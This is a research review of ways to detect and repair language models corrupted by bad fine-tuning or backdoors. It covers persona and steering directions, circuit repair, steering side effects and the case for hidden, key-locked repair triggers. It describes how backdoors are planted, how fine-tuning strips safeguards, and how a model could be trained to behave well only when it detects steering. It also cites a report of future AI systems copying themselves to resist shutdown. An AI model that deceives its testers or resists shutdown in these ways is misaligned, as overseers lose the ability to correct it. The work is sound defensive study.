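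A model compromised by bad training data has no attacker's channel for defenders to use. The direction they correct may even have existed before the attack. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for this direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, each with its own direction. They trained the tool on text from GPT-4o's original training, which preceded any fine-tuning on bad data. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after that fine-tuning, steered the model with each and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour.

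The strongest of these features, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed such answers in the corrupted models. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because doing so makes the bad advice more likely. This also strengthens the character's other habits.

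To achieve this correction, the OpenAI team increased the steering until up to 10% of the answers were incoherent, which would be unacceptable in most products. Light retraining worked at least as well in the same study. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, however, some misbehaviours had not returned to their original level even after more training.

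The feature was perhaps more useful as a warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the ordinary misbehaviour test. An operator could use it to find a corrupted model that seems to behave well.

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers find a vector by comparing the model's activations when they instruct it to be evil, for example, with its activations when they instruct it to be kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can produce a vector from a plain-language description of a trait. Operators can subtract the vector from the model's activations to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced, or use it to measure how strongly the trait is present while the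 model runs.

### Whether one direction can repair many models

If all corrupted models shared one direction, defenders could find it once and use it on all of them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported evidence of a shared direction in 2025. They extracted a direction from one corrupted version of Qwen2.5-14B and found that removing it also made other corrupted versions behave better. But *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) notes that all of these versions came from the same original model.

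The training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Soligo's team had mostly found values above 0.8. Li and colleagues measured an average of 0.77 between versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between the medical version and one trained on insecure code.

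They then tried to correct the medical version. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code version's direction from it raised them to 15.28%, more than three times the rate before correction. A defender who used a direction from someone else's model could therefore make their own model much worse.

A direction can also help defenders find which parts of a model to correct. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, financial and sports advice and ranked the heads by how much each pushed the activations along that version's bad direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's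 top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Model and bad training data | Correction | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Remove its own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Remove the insecure-code version's direction | 4.48% | 15.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, openly harmful advice | Remove its own direction | 21% | 10% |
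| Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Replace the output of five heads | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, financial | Replace the output of five heads | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, sports | Replace the output of five heads | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The Qwen2.5-32B result is from Drake and Eberstadt. The teams used different questions and graders, so the rows show how much each correction achieved but not which model was worst.

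These rates count only answers that are both misaligned and coherent, so a correction that garbled the model's output would also lower them. Haseeb and Tahir checked for this and found that answers were slightly more coherent after the replacement. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect, which supports their choice of heads, though they tested only nine questions. Their method also needs a clean copy of the original model. An operator who has one could often use it instead, unless the fine-tuning had also taught the model something worth keeping.

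None of these corrections removed the misbehaviour completely. Nadaf (2026) offers a possible reason in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf found a small group of directions in Qwen2.5-14B by having it process the same text twice, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one. Removing these directions from a corrupted version of the model while it ran cut misaligned answers by 36%, so other mechanisms may have caused the rest of the misbehaviour.

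Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights of corrupted versions, and all three failed. After one edit, the same small push along the bad directions still brought the misbehaviour back, and about 97% of the signal had re-formed in the part of the activations that the edit was supposed to clear.

This apparent conflict with NEEDLE's success may arise because the two tests took their directions from different models. Kim and colleagues measured the backdoor's direction in the compromised model, while Nadaf took directions from the clean model. Nadaf's directions had almost no overlap with the weight changes caused by the bad training. Editing along those changes might have worked better, but Nadaf did not try it. The results so far favour measuring the direction in the model that needs repair.

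### Steering during training

An operator who has to fine-tune a model on data that might be bad could try to block misbehaviour during training. Nadaf kept the persona directions out of the activations throughout training, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task in the data. That did no harm in this experiment because the task was giving bad advice, but it remains unclear whether the method would let a model learn a useful skill. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead restricted a small set of features and cut misalignment by up to 95% without harming task performance, although the misbehaviour returned when training ran long enough.

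Pushing the model away from the bad direction can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller version. Pushing in random directions did not cause a rise. According to Nadaf's summary of their explanation, the push takes the activations below zero along the direction, and training then compensates. Adding a steering vector can cause this overshoot, but removing the direction can't. The persona vector researchers instead steered towards the bad trait during training, so that the training itself would move the model less in that direction, and then switched the steering off.

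### Side effects on other behaviours

A single direction can affect several behaviours, each of which may also depend on other directions. In OpenAI's study, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Removing only the strongest feature could therefore leave a model that no longer suggests crimes but still gives wrong medical advice.

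Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours and three open models. Side effects were common and often one-way, so that steering behaviour A changed B but not the reverse. A defender can't rule out a side effect by checking only whether two directions look similar. But Ong and colleagues could largely predict the effects from the model's activations before any steering, so operators could screen a repair before applying it.

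Steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when its aim is harmless, and this is the side effect that matters most for a repair. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models toward goals such as tidier data formatting made them easier to talk into harmful answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found similar damage in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and reduced it by removing the part of each steering direction that overlapped with refusal. NEEDLE relies on the same principle. After any correction, an operator should therefore run the full set of safety tests, including tests for faults the model did not have before.

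### Inputs that the tests did not cover

A correction can look complete because the test questions are too different from the bad training data. Li and colleagues gave corrupted models 822 prompts and used the original model's activations to measure how close each prompt was to that data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. An operator who knows or suspects what the bad data was about should test the repaired model on similar questions in the same format.

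Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also greatly change how harmful the answer was. The usual misalignment direction predicted these changes fairly well in one model, with a correlation of 0.69, but not at all in another. So the direction doesn't capture part of what drives the misbehaviour, though these results don't establish how often a correction would fail for that reason.

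A correction may hide a fault until something like a trigger brings it back. When Nadaf gave an edited model a prompt that invited the bad behaviour, the model's preference for misaligned answers rose again. Nadaf measured this preference from the probabilities the model assigned to prepared answers, not from answers it wrote, so the practical effect is uncertain. An operator should still include such prompts in the tests, because a low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary questions could mean that the behaviour now appears only in certain contexts.

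Researchers have also trained models to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the best of seven such models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, reported being steered 95.5% of the time. Detecting the steering did not enable the models to resist it. An ordinary corrupted model without this training would probably be much worse at detecting steering, but an attacker could in principle give a model similar training and teach it to behave well whenever it detects steering. If a defender tested such a model only with the steering on, the repair would appear to have worked. The defender would need to compare the model's answers with the steering on and off, and again after writing the correction into the weights.

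## Whether a model should keep a hidden trigger for authorised repair

Fine-tuning and steering require access to a model's internals, which a developer doesn't have when the model runs on someone else's machine. A developer could instead build a trigger into the model before release and use it later to make faulty or stolen copies behave more safely. Researchers have shown that such triggers are easy to install. It is much harder to get the trigger to the right copies, keep it working and keep other people from using it.

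### Which copies would need a trigger

A company that hosts its own model has better options than a hidden trigger. It can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It loses these powers over any copy whose weights somebody downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hosts can give every user a fix, while developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't guarantee that users will install one. Nobody can recall all the existing copies either. One such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

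Thieves could also copy weights that a company never meant to release. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the possibility that future AI systems will copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down.

In all these cases the trigger has to reach the model as input. Computers infected with PlugX contacted a server, so defenders could reply, but a file of weights doesn't contact anything. If a copy runs a public chatbot, the developer can type the trigger into the chat. If it runs an agent that reads web pages or emails, the developer can put the trigger in one of those. A copy that someone uses privately would probably never receive it. The developer could ask that person to add the trigger to the system prompt, the instructions that come before each conversation, but anyone willing to do that could install a repaired model instead.

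The trigger also can't repair the weights. At most, it can switch the model into a safe mode, where the model refuses harmful requests while the trigger remains in the text it is processing. This resembles the stop command that US authorities sent to Coreflood, whose effect lasted until the computer restarted. The safe mode could end even sooner, because the next conversation would begin without the trigger.

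An agent that can run commands is a partial exception, since a developer could train it to shut down its own server when it reads the trigger. But that would interfere with the owner's computer as well as the model, and would need the same justification as a police removal.

### Backdoor4Good: four useful triggers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, tested whether the technique behind model backdoors could serve the model's owner. They describe the aim with a simple rule, in which *f*(*x*) is the model's normal answer to an input *x* and *U*(*x*) is the answer the owner wants when the trigger is present:

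output = *U*(*x*) if the trigger is present, and *f*(*x*) otherwise

They applied it to four tasks:

| Task | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Answers a harmful request | Refuses |
| Style | Answers neutrally | Adds a friendly opening |
| Identity | Describes itself as an AI assistant | Names its developer |
| Access control | Gives general medical information | Gives a medical answer specific to the patient |

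For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 ordinary examples and 200 with a trigger in the system prompt. They used LoRA, which needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and each run took about two to four minutes. Two of the four models they tried needed only 10 to 20 triggered examples to learn the behaviours almost perfectly. Making the trigger longer had little effect.

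The triggers worked every time in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were in Gemma-2-9B, where the style trigger worked 94% of the time and the access trigger 82%. Without a trigger, the special behaviour appeared in at most 4% of answers.

The researchers report that the models kept their general abilities, but the published scores are weak evidence of this. Every version scored 50% on a two-choice language test, no better than guessing. On a sentiment-recognition test, the versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 72% and 86%, depending on which trigger they had learned.

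In the safety task, the model refused to help create an app for evading speed cameras when the request included the trigger, but complied when it didn't. This kind of safe mode can't replace ordinary safety training, because most conversations would not include the trigger.

Li, Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again. The triggers often survived training on general instructions, but training on computer code weakened some of them, and the safety trigger was especially easy to weaken in certain models. A weakened trigger usually stopped working without causing other odd behaviour. These tests imitated routine updates, not an attempt to remove the trigger. The researchers recommend the method for services that keep control of the system prompt, but anyone who downloads a model controls its system prompt.

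Triggers in the same model can interfere with each other. When the researchers installed all four together, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still responded to each almost perfectly. In Gemma-2-9B, the access trigger became much less reliable, while the others kept working. The researchers suggest that stronger behaviours can override weaker ones. If so, an attacker's backdoor might override a developer's safe mode, though the researchers did not test this.

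### Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment

An earlier method used a secret trigger to protect a hosted model from customers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a customer who uploads a few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack on an OpenAI model that needed ten examples and cost less than $0.20.

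Their defence has four steps:

1. The company creates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens.
2. It adds 11 harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data and puts the secret prompt before each one.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the mixture.
4. It puts the secret prompt before every later conversation, whatever the user asks.

The customer's harmful examples don't contain the secret prompt, so the model learns to link the prompt with safe answers. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the same kind of contrast taught a model to answer Michael in German.

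The researchers attacked two models with 100 harmful examples and measured how often each then answered harmful questions without a recognisable refusal.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| After the attack, with no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| With 11 safety examples but no secret prompt | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| With the full defence | 3.64% | 14.91% |
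| With the full defence, but no secret prompt in later conversations | 26.18% | Not reported |

The defence restored Llama's refusals almost completely, but only while the company kept supplying the prompt, which someone running a downloaded copy could leave out. The method therefore works best for a company that controls both training and conversations, and such a company doesn't need a hidden way to reach its model.

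Later studies differ on how well planted triggers survive retraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), fine-tuning on 100 examples of good behaviour cut a trigger's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in a smaller model. But the trigger in *BadReasoner* (2025), which was designed to make a model reason for too long, survived fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. Hubinger's sleeper agents also kept their backdoors through safety training. A developer therefore couldn't assume a repair trigger would still work after others had modified the model.

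Some of those people would try to remove the trigger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can strip a model's safeguards in minutes. Honest users could also remove a repair trigger by accident, since tools that remove unknown backdoors may not distinguish the developer's from an attacker's. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a method meant to remove backdoors while preserving legitimate watermarks, which are hidden signatures that identify a model's owner. The paper also reports that a second backdoor is easier to plant in a model that already has one. If this applies to well-meant triggers too, a repair trigger could make every copy of the model easier to attack.

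### Locking the trigger with a secret key

Anyone who sees an ordinary trigger in use can copy it, and a scanner may be able to reconstruct it from the model. Malware authors deal with the same problem by signing their commands. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a signature check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

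Their example is a loan classifier that a bank has ordered from a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret signing key and puts the matching public key into the model. Each input has three parts: the content *w*, the answer *y* that the key holder wants, and a space for a signature *s*. The model then follows this rule:

output = *y* if *s* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and the normal answer otherwise

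The signature can be hidden in small details of the loan application, such as the last digits of the amount. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who collects many signed applications still can't sign a new one, which solves the problem of imitation, at least for classifiers.

A developer can't add this protection by fine-tuning on examples, the method Backdoor4Good used. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, anyone else with that many examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises them too. So if the rule is too hard for others to learn this way, the developer can't teach it to the model this way either.

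Kaneko tested the argument on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, four language models recognised new ones with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders who trained their own models reached 85–93%. In the other version, a secret calculation like those used in cryptography determined from all 16 numbers whether a list was a trigger, and neither the original models nor the defenders' models did better than guessing.

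The proof holds only if the defender has enough representative examples, so it doesn't mean anyone can discover a secret phrase the developer has never used. But a developer who wants the protection of a signature has to put the check into the model some other way. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) placed it in a separate component beside an image classifier. Researchers have also built cryptographic calculations into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

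### What the key does not solve

If someone steals the signing key, they can trigger every copy that still has the check. The developer can't replace the key in those copies, for the same reason it needed the trigger.

A signature also doesn't stop the rightful key holder from abusing the trigger. In the design by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the key holder can make the classifier give any of its possible answers. A developer could build a repair trigger that only makes the model refuse requests, but an employee or a government with the key could still use it to silence a critic's chatbot.

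A signed command could also be open to replay. In the loan example, the signature covers a particular application, so it doesn't work for another. A signed message that only ordered a safe mode would work for anyone who had seen it. Sality prevented replay with serial numbers, but a model can't store the number of the last command it received. The developer could sign an expiry date, but the model would then need a trustworthy source for the current date.

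Retraining is less likely to remove a signature check than an ordinary trigger. On ordinary inputs the check always finds an invalid signature, so small changes to its weights usually don't affect the model's errors, and training doesn't change those weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that a developer can protect a whole network from this kind of training by running three copies of it and taking the majority answer. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, so the majority stays the same.

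Someone who has the weights and deliberately edits the model is a bigger problem, because the signature design doesn't hide the check from them. They could remove the check, or replace the developer's public key with their own and take over the trigger, much as the FBI took control of Qakbot's relays by installing a new key.

Hiding the check better would make it harder to remove, but would also make the model harder for users to trust. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed that a trainer can give certain networks a backdoor that even someone with all the weights can't reliably detect. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which the researchers suggest could serve as proof of who trained the model, but it doesn't create a safe mode. Even a well-hidden backdoor can be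 lost. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

Users of a model with a hidden repair trigger would have to trust the developer's claim that it contained no other hidden triggers. Backdoor4Good gives the owner control of the triggers and hides them from end users, although it also describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent. It calls for tools that can check a model's triggers against a declared policy.

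Developers can plant a trigger openly. The language model Gaperon-8B contains a harmless one, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used it to study how triggers work. A developer could likewise disclose a key-protected trigger, because its security depends on the key, but a thief would then know what to remove.

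### The argument for an authorised trigger

None of these papers proposes a trigger for repairing models on other people's machines, so the comparison with police removals is this text's own. The case for such a trigger rests on four premises:

1. Some copies will be dangerous, and the people running them won't fix them.
2. The trigger can reach those copies.
3. It will still work when it does.
4. Only authorised people can use it, and they will use it properly.

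The first is plausible. Many owners left malware on their computers even after public warnings, and there is little reason to expect people who download models to be more careful. The second holds mainly for public chatbots and for agents that read text from outside.

The third premise is weakest for the most dangerous copies. A criminal who has modified a model to help with attacks has much more reason than a careless user to look for a trigger and remove it. A repair trigger would therefore work best on careless users' copies, and some of those users might have installed an ordinary update if the developer had offered one. A secret key supports the first half of the fourth premise, unless someone steals or replaces the key, but it doesn't support the second half.

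The main argument against the trigger is that it would create a new risk. Police removals used channels that criminals had already installed on compromised computers. A repair trigger would also add a channel to every healthy copy of the model, and most of those would never need repair. Wifatch is a closer comparison because it kept its own backdoors on the devices it protected. Requiring signed commands didn't make those backdoors safe.

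A developer could reply that having made the model gives it a better claim to intervene than the FBI had with a stranger's router. It could also make the trigger a condition of the licence. That would be a fair answer for users who knowingly accepted the trigger, but it wouldn't cover the customers of a business that had built the model into its own product.

The table compares the proposal with safeguards that some of the police removals had.

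| Condition | Example from computers | A repair trigger in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | The Exchange warrant listed each web shell | Difficult, because identical copies respond to the same trigger |
| Limited command | PlugX's self-delete command removed only PlugX | Possible, if the trigger can cause only refusals |
| Prior testing | The FBI tested its commands on its own equipment | Possible for the original model, but not for every modified version |
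| Reversibility | Restarting a router undid the KV Botnet settings | Good, because the effect ends when the trigger leaves the input |
| Notice | The FBI emailed Exchange owners or asked their providers to tell them | Easy before release, but difficult after a use because downloads are hard to trace |
| Outside authorisation | A judge approved the removal | Possible, if the developer can't sign a command without a court or regulator |

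The proposal's clearest advantage is that it is reversible, but even a temporary safe mode could do harm if a clinic's software suddenly stopped answering medical questions. Outside authorisation would also need a new legal basis, because American warrants have treated malware as evidence or a tool of crime on a damaged computer, and a lawfully downloaded model is usually not evidence or a tool of crime.

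Developers of open-weight models could offer automatic updates that users agree to in advance. Users could see what they were accepting, and an update could replace the faulty weights, which a trigger can't do. Updates wouldn't reach people who refused them, but the people most determined to misuse a model could also remove a trigger.

A secret trigger is easier to justify in weights that a company never intends to release. No outside user would download a hidden mechanism, a thief would have no right to be consulted, and the company could block the trigger in its own service. The trigger would be most useful against a stolen or self-copying model that reads messages from strangers. But the company would have to protect the signing key better than it had protected the weights, and it couldn't test the trigger on the stolen copy without revealing the trigger to anyone watching.
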